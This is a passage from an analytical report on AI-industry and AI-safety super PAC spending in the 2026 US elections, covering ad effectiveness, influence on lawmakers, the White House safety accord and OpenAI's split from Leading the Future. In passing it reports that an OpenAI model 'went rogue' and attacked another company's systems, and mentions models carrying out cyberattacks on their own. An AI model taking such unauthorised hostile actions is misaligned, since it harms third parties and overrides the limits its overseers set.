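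But Leading the Future had preferred likely winners from the start. In the March primaries, well before the retreat, it supported two Texas Republicans whom Trump had endorsed. Fox News later reported that the group would spend $1.5 million on three candidates in safe Republican districts, two of them also endorsed by Trump. Apart from the Bores and Graham races, the network spent an average of only about $500,000 per race, which makes sense as a way to gain friends but not to win control of Congress.

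The backlash theory doesn't easily explain why Public First, whose position on AI was popular, also spent very little on the general election. Both networks needed allies in both parties, and spending heavily in the races that would decide control of Congress could have antagonized whichever party they opposed. Besides, the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat.

A plan to befriend winners doesn't fully explain the spending either, because Fairshake had the same plan and still spent tens of millions in Ohio. The most likely explanation is that Leading the Future always meant to spend mostly on safe candidates, and that public hostility discouraged it from adding a large autumn attack like Fairshake's. Graham, the network's one big exception, was also a safe candidate at first.

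### Do campaign ads change votes?

The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 such experiments, mostly on mail, phone calls and home visits. In general elections, where most voters already had a party, the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. The experiments did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters decide, but far fewer of them studied these contests.

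Those experiments provide less evidence about television and online video ads, which the AI groups used heavily. In a 2020 study, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck randomly assigned ads, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, to about 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments. Seeing an ad moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points on average. Participants answered soon after watching, so the effect on election day may have been smaller.

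The effects of political ads seem to fade quickly. Early in the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and three colleagues persuaded Rick Perry's campaign to randomize where and when it advertised. A week of heavy television advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five points, but most of that gain had disappeared a week later.

Less famous candidates have more to gain from advertising. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018 by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different amounts of advertising. They found that ads had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races, and that ads worked mainly by persuading people rather than by getting more supporters to vote.

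The effect of campaign spending is hard to measure because donors give to strong candidates, so spending and votes would be correlated even if spending had no effect. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt got around this by studying House candidates who ran against each other more than once, which kept candidate quality roughly constant. He found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars gained a candidate only about 0.3 percentage points. At that rate, $1 million today would add a little over one point. Marquette Law School's *Rating the Battleground Districts in the Wisconsin Legislature* similarly calculates that the benefits of campaign spending in those races are "real but quite small".

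South Carolina shows what such effects would mean in a general election. If every voter in the state had seen an ad for Graham, and it had moved 0.7 per cent of them from Andrews to her and lasted until they voted, Andrews's lead would have shrunk by twice that, or 1.4 points. Andrews won by 4.5 points. The ads may have worked better than this because Graham was less well known than a presidential candidate, but they would have needed to be more than three times as effective for her to win.

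Valerie Foushee's House primary in North Carolina may be the clearest case in 2026 of AI money deciding who would hold a seat, though nobody can know how the vote would have gone without it. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting her, and she led by little more than 1,000 votes as the race headed for a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). If the ads persuaded even 600 people who would otherwise have voted for her main rival, they won her the nomination. Spending $1.6 million could quite plausibly have that effect in a House primary.

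The research also suggests that much of the rest of the spending won very few extra seats. A candidate who is 20 points ahead doesn't need another point. In Manhattan, where both sides bought ads, some of the effects must have cancelled out.

### What the groups said about their results

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. The claim had some basis, since Leading the Future had lost its most expensive general-election race. But most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. The industry's losses came mainly from voters turning against Republicans. Public First had spent too little in November to take much credit. Its co-founder, Brad Carson, told CNBC in the summer that it would spend money in 50 to 60 races, but by 22 October Citation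 Needed had found spending in only 14.

Leading the Future measured success by the "deep bench" of allies that its spokesman described to Axios in July. It can count dozens of primary winners among them, many in seats their party was almost certain to keep, and the defeats of Graham and Buckhout barely reduce the number. The group can fairly call these winners allies, but it would be misleading to imply that its money put them in office.

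Bores, who lost, told *The Intercept* that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, at least twice what it had spent attacking him.

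## Did the spending change what lawmakers, companies and the White House did?

AI policy changed a lot while the super PACs were spending, but election spending explains little of what happened. Legislators wrote more safety bills, the Trump administration began to supervise frontier developers, and OpenAI endorsed the kind of state laws that Leading the Future had initially opposed. Congress passed neither a preemption law nor a safety law. The spending's clearest effect was on OpenAI, where staff objected so strongly to Leading the Future that Greg Brockman, one of its main donors, stopped giving.

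### What money buys from officials

Campaign Legal Center argues that super PAC spending can decide whether a new member of Congress supports a bill that their corporate backers oppose. Political scientists have found good evidence that donors get more attention from officials, but much weaker evidence that donations change how officials vote.

The best evidence on access comes from an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone due to attend had given money to political campaigns, but the researchers randomly varied whether the request called them local donors or just local constituents. When the request called them donors, 12.5 per cent of offices offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 per cent when it called them constituents. The experiment did not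 test whether the meetings changed anyone's position.

In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of whether campaign contributions affect lawmakers' votes. In three cases out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donor's interests. Interest groups mostly give to members who already agree with them, so a member who takes an industry's money and votes its way might have done so anyway. In a 2020 paper, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies whose favored candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost. They found that backing the winner did not raise a company's share price.

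Money may have more influence over a bill's details. Amy McKay studied the Senate committee that helped write the 2010 health care law, and found that senators were more likely to propose an amendment if the lobbyists who asked for it had given them money. In an AI law, a detail such as the revenue threshold or the deadline for reporting incidents can matter as much as whether the bill passes.

These findings may not apply to AI super PACs. Most of the studies were of contributions to candidates, which are tiny compared with a super PAC's spending. The effect of threats would also not show up in these studies. In a 2013 model, Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan showed that an interest group can win over a legislator just by threatening to fund an opponent.

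### Lawmakers kept writing AI bills

If Leading the Future had frightened legislators, fewer of them would probably have sponsored AI safety bills after it named Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025, or their bills would have been weaker.

New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence that the spending changed what politicians did. A month after the announcement, with the first attack ad already running, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to weaken the act. She was up for re-election in 2026 and had reason to avoid a fight with rich donors. But California had turned from SB 1047 to the milder SB 53 before any AI super PAC existed, and Hochul may simply have wanted a similar law.

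The threat of super PAC spending did not stop Illinois legislators from passing SB 315, which requires the outside audits that California had dropped. They had passed it by early June 2026, even though Illinois was one of the four states where Leading the Future had promised to start and they had seen what happened to Bores. The industry was divided over the bill. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it, but OpenAI endorsed it. Transformer reported that Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, also endorsed the bill after it passed.

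In Congress, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes four bipartisan efforts under way in September:

| Main sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; override state laws on AI development for three years |
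| Sens. Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
| Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| Sens. John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Text not yet published; builds on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability |

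None of the bills had enough support to pass, so sponsoring one took little courage. Still, each had a Republican sponsor while Donald Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Republicans who were willing to contradict Trump were unlikely to be much afraid of Leading the Future.

Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting one of these sponsors, Moran, in the autumn, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It did so even though the kill switch bill would give the government a power that no version of the RAISE Act contained. Other members could reasonably conclude that they could sponsor a strict safety bill without losing the network's support, let alone being attacked by it. Candidates were speaking out too. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before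 he won his Senate race.

New AI models probably did more than either network to produce these bills. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, linked the growing number of bills to concern about powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable, even though he had reason to credit his own group's spending. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that by September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, though not necessarily soon.

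The threat of spending by Leading the Future may still have stopped some bills. Nobody can count them, because a state legislator who quietly dropped an idea in January 2026 would have left no record of it. But if the group did discourage some sponsors, other pressures brought in more than it discouraged.

Voting records can't yet settle whether the spending changed lawmakers' behavior, because many of the candidates the networks supported were challengers or ran for open seats and could not take office before January 2027. Even then, a vote for preemption by a Republican whom Leading the Future supported would prove little, because most Republican leaders favored preemption before the group existed. It would be stronger evidence if a member who had opposed preemption changed sides after receiving the group's help.

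### Preemption after the December order

Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for a federal law overriding state AI rules, according to Transformer. The campaign coincided with a second attempt in Congress to pass one. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were seeking support for new preemption language. That attempt failed in early December, a week before Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

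After the order, the White House released its framework for a preemption law in March 2026. Obernolte and Trahan released their own draft on 4 June. It would override state laws for three years and write some existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

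Unlike the ten-year moratorium the House passed in 2025, the three-year bill would replace state rules with a federal requirement to publish safety frameworks, much like SB 53's. But it would presumably also suspend state laws that go further, including Illinois's audit requirement.

Much of the remaining disagreement was over whether a federal law should set a minimum standard (a "floor") or a maximum (a "ceiling"). If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". He pointed out that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill whose federal privacy standard was a floor.

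The two networks' positions also moved closer together. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future denied that his group opposed state laws and cited its support for the amended RAISE Act. Carson said that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Republican leaders shifted less. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do".

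Neither network did much to cause the stalemate or the narrower proposal. The Senate had removed the first moratorium before either network existed, and Public First had barely started when the second attempt failed. A preemption bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate throughout, and Democrats such as Maria Cantwell would not give up state laws for a weak federal standard. Leading the Future's $10 million campaign didn't change that. At most, it helped keep preemption on the agenda, but Scalise and the White House were doing so anyway.

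In June, Demand Progress warned in *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026) that Trump and congressional leaders were pushing for preemption again. By September, Everett and Gold described the window for passing any AI law before the elections as essentially shut in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026). The only measure that still had a plausible chance was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

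Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto. So a bill that only preempts state laws has almost no chance in the new Congress, and a strong safety bill would probably have to include some preemption to win Republican votes.

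Democrats can hold hearings without Trump's agreement. Greg Casar, a House Democrat, said before the election that his party would summon the heads of AI companies if it won, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The White House begins to supervise AI developers

When Leading the Future chose Bores as its target, the administration and most of the leading AI companies wanted as few rules as possible. By the time he lost in June 2026, the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models, Politico reported. Over the summer it was working out the details of an executive order on AI, while Sam Altman and other executives lobbied officials in private meetings. An opinion article in Common Dreams criticized Altman for lobbying only days after an OpenAI model had "gone rogue" and attacked another company's systems (apparently those of Hugging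 Face, a platform for sharing AI models).

In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman supported the idea the same day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Trump was hostile at first, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to Roll Call, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies "can self-police", but that he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House.

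Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the companies' leaders signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. A body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. According to Hashim and Irwin, it ordered a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biology and of losing control of models, and it began work on a system for reporting incidents.

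The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The largest developers have now promised Trump the outside audits that California dropped, but a company that misses the deadline will not be breaking the law. The agreement is much closer to Johnson's self-policing than to the binding rules that Public First wants, and Trump could sign it without giving up his opposition to legislation.

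Super PAC money probably had little to do with any of this. The White House had disliked Leading the Future from the start, and Public First's Republican committee spent far too little to worry a president whose own super PAC received $25 million from the Brockmans alone. If political money did buy influence over the accord, it more likely did so through gifts to Trump's super PAC than through ads in congressional primaries. Those gifts may not be needed to explain such influence, because the White House could hardly have negotiated the accord without the people who run the largest AI companies.

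AI incidents explain the timing of the White House's change better than the spending does. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find serious software flaws, is more likely to have started the change than the attack on Hugging Face. That attack can't have started it, because the White House had already shown interest in frontier models by June, before the attack. The hacking incidents and the industry's own warnings then made it harder for the administration to do nothing in September, five weeks before an election.

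Public opinion probably helped too, although few people were going to vote on AI. Hashim and colleagues report that less than 0.5 per cent of voters in a *New York Times* and Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. Worry about AI was still widespread, and a voluntary accord gave Trump an easy way to respond to it.

### OpenAI distances itself from Leading the Future

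OpenAI had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. In the spring of 2026 it was still backing an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, which disappointed some of its staff. They were also unhappy about Leading the Future, which Brockman had funded and Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had helped set up. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC.

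Lehane then told reporters that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics" of the group and that he was no longer involved. In a statement on 1 June, OpenAI said that the Brockmans' support was personal, that the company neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations", and that it had given nothing to any super PAC. It added that advocacy groups should not use tactics such as astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous fake accounts on X.

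Some employees were pleased with the statement. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said the company could now show congressional staff a post that criticised the super PAC's tactics. The Tech Oversight Project called the statement "outright lies" and said the company and the super PAC were "two sides of the same coin".

Messages from inside the network also contradicted the statement. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who was in charge, he said that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt directly with Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who ran Leading the Future. A Leading the Future spokesman said that none of its groups had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans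 had given to Build American AI or been involved with it.

The denials about money may be literally true. When Leading the Future's main committee gave money to Build American AI in October 2025, about half of the committee's funds had come from the Brockmans, and Leamer could easily have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's. His claim that funders had a say is harder to dismiss, since he ran one of the network's main organisations. But he said other people handled that relationship, and he gave no example of a decision that OpenAI had influenced. The messages show that at least one senior person in the network saw OpenAI as a backer, but not that the company gave the network orders.

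OpenAI's policies changed along with its public statements. It dropped the liability bill, endorsed SB 315, and suggested that SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could become the model for federal law, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism". On 3 June the company published a plan for a federal framework that would build on the state safety laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing frontier models, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026). By late June it supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, Politico reported.

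Brockman backed away as well. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. On about 11 June he told staff in a Slack message that they had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. The message became public on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future had announced $125 million for 2025, but its super PACs had received only roughly $76 million by June. If the announced total included the couple's second gift, the missing $25 million would explain about half of the gap.

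Carson told Politico that pressure from Public First's super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself. The dates don't fit this claim very well, because the meeting with Lehane took place in May, before Public First's committee had spent most of its money on Bores. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company, but the group launched only in June, and its gifts from OpenAI staff became public in July, after Brockman's message.

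Pressure from staff is the most likely reason for OpenAI's change. They complained first, the company responded within weeks, and Brockman cited the distraction to them when he explained his decision. They were reacting largely to what Leading the Future had done with his money, so the spending did change OpenAI's behaviour, but in a direction that the super PAC's other main donors can't have wanted. AI companies are unusually vulnerable to staff pressure because they depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work at a rival.

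OpenAI's staff are a weaker explanation for its new policies. The company had commercial reasons to accept laws like SB 53, which cost it little and might head off stricter ones. It also had to answer for its models' behaviour after the summer's incidents, though it had endorsed SB 315 before them. If every large state was going to pass a safety law anyway, a federal law based on the mildest of them would suit the company.

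Leading the Future's positions shifted at about the same time. Besides endorsing SB 315, it backed the RAISE Act while still spending millions against one of the law's authors. Transformer noted that the group's new positions followed OpenAI's and departed from those of Andreessen Horowitz, its other main funder. That fits Leamer's remark about funders having a say. But both laws had already passed, and the group gave up nothing by endorsing them and looked more reasonable to voters.

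The new positions did not bring in new money. Leading the Future reported no donations between July and September, and an adviser to the investor Ron Conway, one of its first backers, said Conway regretted giving to it, according to Hashim and Irwin. Hashim and Irwin blame the group for alienating donors from both parties, underestimating OpenAI's staff, and above all defending positions that became untenable after the summer's AI incidents.

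Altman said in an October interview with *Politico* that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this as a confession of failure. His point was narrower, judging by a Russian translation of the interview, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (ИноСМИ, 2026). He doubted that political spending could make people like AI, and thought the industry should deal with the problems that worried them. He did not discuss whether the money had frightened legislators. He also had good reason to criticise the super PAC, since his company had spent four months trying to separate itself from it. In the same interview he praised the White House accord and said he would welcome stronger measures. He also proposed a new system of liability for companies whose models carry out cyberattacks on their own, although in the spring OpenAI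 had been supporting a bill to limit AI companies' liability.

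## Is election spending a good use of AI safety advocates' money?

Until 2025, people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI did research, advised officials and helped draft bills, but mostly stayed out of elections. Then Leading the Future threatened to defeat the sponsors of such bills, which persuaded some of these advocates that good arguments were no longer enough. They had a good case for keeping money ready to defend a sponsor under attack, but a much weaker one for spending $15 million on a single House primary.

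### How advocates worked before 2025

The AI safety field kept quiet on purpose, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Its members thought a small group of very smart people could prevent disaster without the public's help, and feared publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to fear this, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of the danger but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

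Researchers studied how governments could oversee AI, briefed congressional staff and took government jobs. Later, advocacy groups helped write state bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, was an official sponsor of California's SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill and works to pass it.

All this work depends on finding a legislator who will sponsor a bill. Sponsoring one carried visible risks even before Leading the Future existed, according to *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) by Eric Neyman, who has written about political donations for several years. Neyman writes that technology lobbyists spent heavily against the RAISE Act, with an implicit threat to spend against legislators who helped it. New York's legislative leaders decide which bills get a vote, and Bores used up a great deal of goodwill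 to get a vote on his bill.

In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (April 2026), Neyman reported that his friends in AI policy in Washington thought Leading the Future was succeeding in scaring politicians. This is second-hand evidence from someone who was asking readers to donate to Bores, and the many AI bills that followed suggest that the fear was not widespread. But advocates had to decide how much to spend before they could know that.

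### What charities may not do

Most AI safety research organisations are charities, known as 501(c)(3)s after their section of the tax code. Federal law bars them from supporting or opposing any candidate, and a charity that does so can lose its tax exemption. Charities may lobby for bills, but only as a limited part of their work. A charity that opts into the tax code's fixed limits can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying.

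A charity can therefore publish a study of AI audits and brief a senator about it, but it can't tell voters to re-elect the senator for supporting audits. Groups that want to do more usually set up a separate 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a 501(c)(4) called the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A charity's staff may still give their own money to candidates on their own time.

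The tax rules also favor research over politics. Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to 501(c)(4)s, super PACs or candidates. A donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity can give $1 million to a research institute for the same after-tax cost as a $650,000 political gift.

Large funders also have to consider their reputations. A reader of Neyman's update suggested that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, should give Bores $1 million through its 501(c)(4). Another replied that this would be illegal, but that the 501(c)(4) could give the money to a super PAC. The first reader thought, but wasn't sure, that Coefficient Giving mostly avoided such donations because they might harm its other causes.

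### Why a smaller fund might be enough

Daniel Eth, who blogs as danieleth, had expected the AI industry to become about as politically dominant as crypto. He changed his mind when Public First launched, even though it planned to spend only $50 million to $100 million. His main reason was that each extra dollar of political spending achieves less than the one before. The first ads in a primary tell voters that a candidate exists, while later ads have to persuade people who already know. A group also tends to enter the races it cares about most first.

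As an illustration, suppose that a fund's influence grows with the square root of its spending, so that four times the money buys only twice the influence. A $50 million fund would then have 71 per cent of the influence of a $100 million fund, and its next dollar would add 41 per cent more influence than the larger fund's next dollar.

The square root is only an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Other curves give quite different answers.

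| Assumed curve | Influence of $50 million, as a share of the influence of $100 million |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | 50% |
| Square root of spending | 71% |
| The first $40 million achieves nothing, then square root of the rest | 41% |

On the last curve, the smaller fund gets less for each dollar than the larger one. That would be strange for ads in a House primary, where a few hundred thousand dollars can introduce an unknown candidate to voters. It is more plausible for intimidation, because a fund has to be large before many politicians believe it might spend against them.

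Eth had other reasons for optimism. The public wanted AI regulated, and Leading the Future might have to divide its money among other fights, such as those over data centres and energy. Politicians had always known that AI companies could spend heavily on elections, so a well-funded group on the other side would surprise them more.

He then suggested that Public First's donors could match Leading the Future dollar for dollar and beat it easily. His argument that returns decline is a reason for caution, because the second $50 million would then buy much less than the first.

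Declining returns also count against how Public First spent its money. On the square-root curve, $15 million spent on one race buys 3.9 units of influence, while $1.5 million spent on each of ten races buys 12.2 units in total. In Bores's primary, the groups supporting him outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so they probably got less for each dollar than Leading the Future did.

### Paying to defend sponsors

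This calculation leaves out Public First's promise to stand by politicians who backed AI safeguards, which gave it another reason to spend heavily on Bores. Such a promise works like insurance. In the earlier example, a one-in-six chance of being attacked was enough to deter a legislator from sponsoring a safety bill. If the legislator expects a friendly fund to halve the damage, the chance has to reach one in three. The fund pays only when an attack comes, so it can reassure dozens of sponsors while defending a few.

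The promise has little effect until the fund has kept it at least once. After Bores's primary, Leading the Future spent no money to defeat anyone else in 2026. Shortly before the November election, Sledge suggested that the primary might have "forced the industry to step away from the limelight". If Public First's $15 million helped cause that, it also protected every other sponsor, which would matter far more than one seat in the House.

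But Leading the Future had other reasons to stop, including public anger over data centres and objections from OpenAI's staff. Two other groups together spent nearly $6 million supporting Bores, so with $5 million from Public First, his side would still have outspent Leading the Future. Legislators would probably have found that almost as reassuring as $15 million.

Money can't undo all the harm of being attacked either. A reader of Neyman's update pointed out that hostile ads are unpleasant for a candidate even if they don't lose votes. A cheaper idea from the same discussion was to convince influential commentators that the attacks had raised Bores's chances. The threat of attack ads deters only politicians who believe the ads will hurt their chances, so good evidence that they don't could be as useful as a lot of advertising.

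### The case for giving directly to Bores

Neyman's appeal came out on 20 October 2025, the day Bores entered the race. Neyman planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000 and called the campaign one of the best opportunities he had seen to reduce existential risk from AI. A direct gift can buy more television time than the same gift to a super PAC, because in the last 45 days before a primary, stations must charge candidates their lowest rate but can charge super PACs more.

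Neyman estimated that $85,000 given that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. He reached that figure in four steps:

1. Bores had a 1.6 per cent chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. Winning one more vote cost about $300, so $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise his chance of winning by 1.6 points. That is roughly $188,000 per point.
3. Money given on the first day was worth two and a half times as much as money given in 2026, because strong early fundraising attracts endorsements. This brought the cost down to $75,000.
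4. The donations might provoke more spending against Bores. Taking off 10 per cent for this raised the cost to about $85,000.

*Epistemic spot check*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rebuilt the model and found its structure reasonable but its inputs more uncertain than Neyman had allowed, above all the cost of a vote. It also considered 10 per cent too small a discount for provoking the other side, but had no evidence for a better number.

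| Estimate | Cost of raising Bores's chance by one point |
|---|---|
| Neyman, for gifts on launch day | $85,000 (even odds of being between $40,000 and $170,000) |
| Neyman, for gifts later in 2025 | $105,000 |
| *Epistemic spot check* | Even odds of being between $36,000 and $380,000 |
| Neyman, April 2026 | Just under $350,000 |

By April, a donation bought about a quarter as much as it had on launch day. It was too late for early fundraising to impress anyone, and Neyman thought $3,500 would now win about five votes instead of twelve, mainly because outside groups and the campaign itself had more money than he had expected. Returns had declined this far before Public First's committee had spent most of its $15 million. At five votes for $3,500, closing Bores's 4,303-vote losing margin would have cost another $3 million, and the cost per vote had probably risen further by June.

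Neyman also estimated the value of a victory. He thought that wise government decisions instead of unwise ones would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounted for a tenth of the government's importance, and that having Bores there would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. He multiplied these numbers, then doubled the result because Bores might later take another role, such as cabinet secretary. This gave a reduction in risk of 1 in 5,000.

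That would be an enormous benefit for one House seat, but every number in the chain is a guess, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The calculation also leaves out who would win if Bores lost. If Micah Lasher would do 80 per cent as much good on AI as Bores, electing Bores instead of him is worth only a fifth of the estimate, or 1 in 25,000. Neyman also argued that a Bores victory would encourage other legislators to sponsor safety bills despite the industry's opposition, a benefit that doesn't depend on how good Lasher is.

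### Carrick Flynn's campaign in 2022

Four years earlier, another wealthy super PAC had backed Carrick Flynn, a candidate from the AI safety world, in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and advised Congress and the White House on preparing for pandemics, according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. He campaigned on green jobs and pandemic prevention, and did not list AI safety among his main themes.

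Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent $11.4 million on the race, according to ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race*. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, spent another $939,000 in the primary, and Flynn's own campaign spent $1.15 million. Together, the three spent about $13.5 million.

Flynn won 18.4 per cent of the vote. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the nomination with 36.8 per cent and then won the seat. Flynn received 13,052 votes, so his side spent about $1,030 per vote. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the figure at $1,217, but it appeared before the count was final.

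Most voters knew Flynn only from television. Willamette Week reports that he never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and that he angered environmentalists by attacking efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. The super PAC backing him made things worse near the end with a confusing ad about abortion and a burst of attacks on Salinas that had no visible effect. The money also became an issue. Matt West, one of his opponents, filed an FEC complaint accusing Flynn and Bankman-Fried of illegal coordination. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Flynn's spokesman called the charge fabricated and said Flynn and Bankman-Fried had never met.

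Flynn's defeat is good evidence that ads can't replace a local reputation. It is weaker evidence against defending someone like Bores, who had already won elections, written an important law and gained union support. Bores got nearly twice Flynn's share of the vote, and outside groups supporting him spent about $560 per vote he received. Still, both men lost to state legislators with stronger local backing. In both races, advocates could have spent a small fraction of the money on building a relationship with the likely winner.

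After his fraud conviction, Bankman-Fried also became a liability to the wider movement, and Leading the Future featured him in its first ad against Bores.

### Richer opponents and one large donor

A company fighting regulation can treat political spending as a business investment. If a law would cost the AI industry $1 billion, spending $100 million to oppose it pays off if the spending lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. People who donate because they fear a catastrophe get no financial return, so they may stop giving sooner.

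Donations to one side may also provoke donations to the other. If Neyman had assumed that hostile spending would cancel half the value of a gift to Bores, instead of a tenth, his estimate would have risen from $85,000 to $150,000.

This escalation did not happen in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent less against Bores than it had promised before Public First entered the race. Safety advocates also may not always have less money. Eth listed early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI among Public First's potential donors, and a stock market listing would make it easier for Anthropic's staff to turn their shares into donations. But Andreessen Horowitz and Meta could each afford to spend far more than they did in 2026, and one autumn of low spending doesn't prove that they won't.

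Political skill may matter more than money. In the comments on the LessWrong post *AI lobbying is not normal*, one reader asked why other industries didn't copy Fairshake if $100 million could buy so much influence. Another answered that the people running Fairshake must be very good at politics, which made it more worrying that they were also behind Leading the Future. If that's right, safety advocates would not match the industry's influence just by matching its budget. Since then, though, Leading the Future has had much less success than Fairshake, even with some of the same people running it.

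Relying on Anthropic is a more serious problem. Its $40 million was between about 40% and 50% of what Public First Action said it had raised, depending on whether the announced total included the second gift. Whatever Anthropic's motives, Public First Action would find it hard to campaign for a rule that the company opposed. It could also lose the company's money at short notice. In February 2026, for example, Leading the Future was still expecting Greg and Anna Brockman's second $25 million within weeks, according to Stan, but the money never came.

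The connection to Anthropic also makes it easy to dismiss the whole effort as one company's lobbying. Campaign Legal Center puts Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz in an "incredibly small group" spending money to buy political influence. Advocates who say they want to hold AI companies accountable have to explain why an AI company is their largest known donor. Researchers and charities that never took part in the elections may have to answer the same question.

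### The risk of making safety a partisan cause

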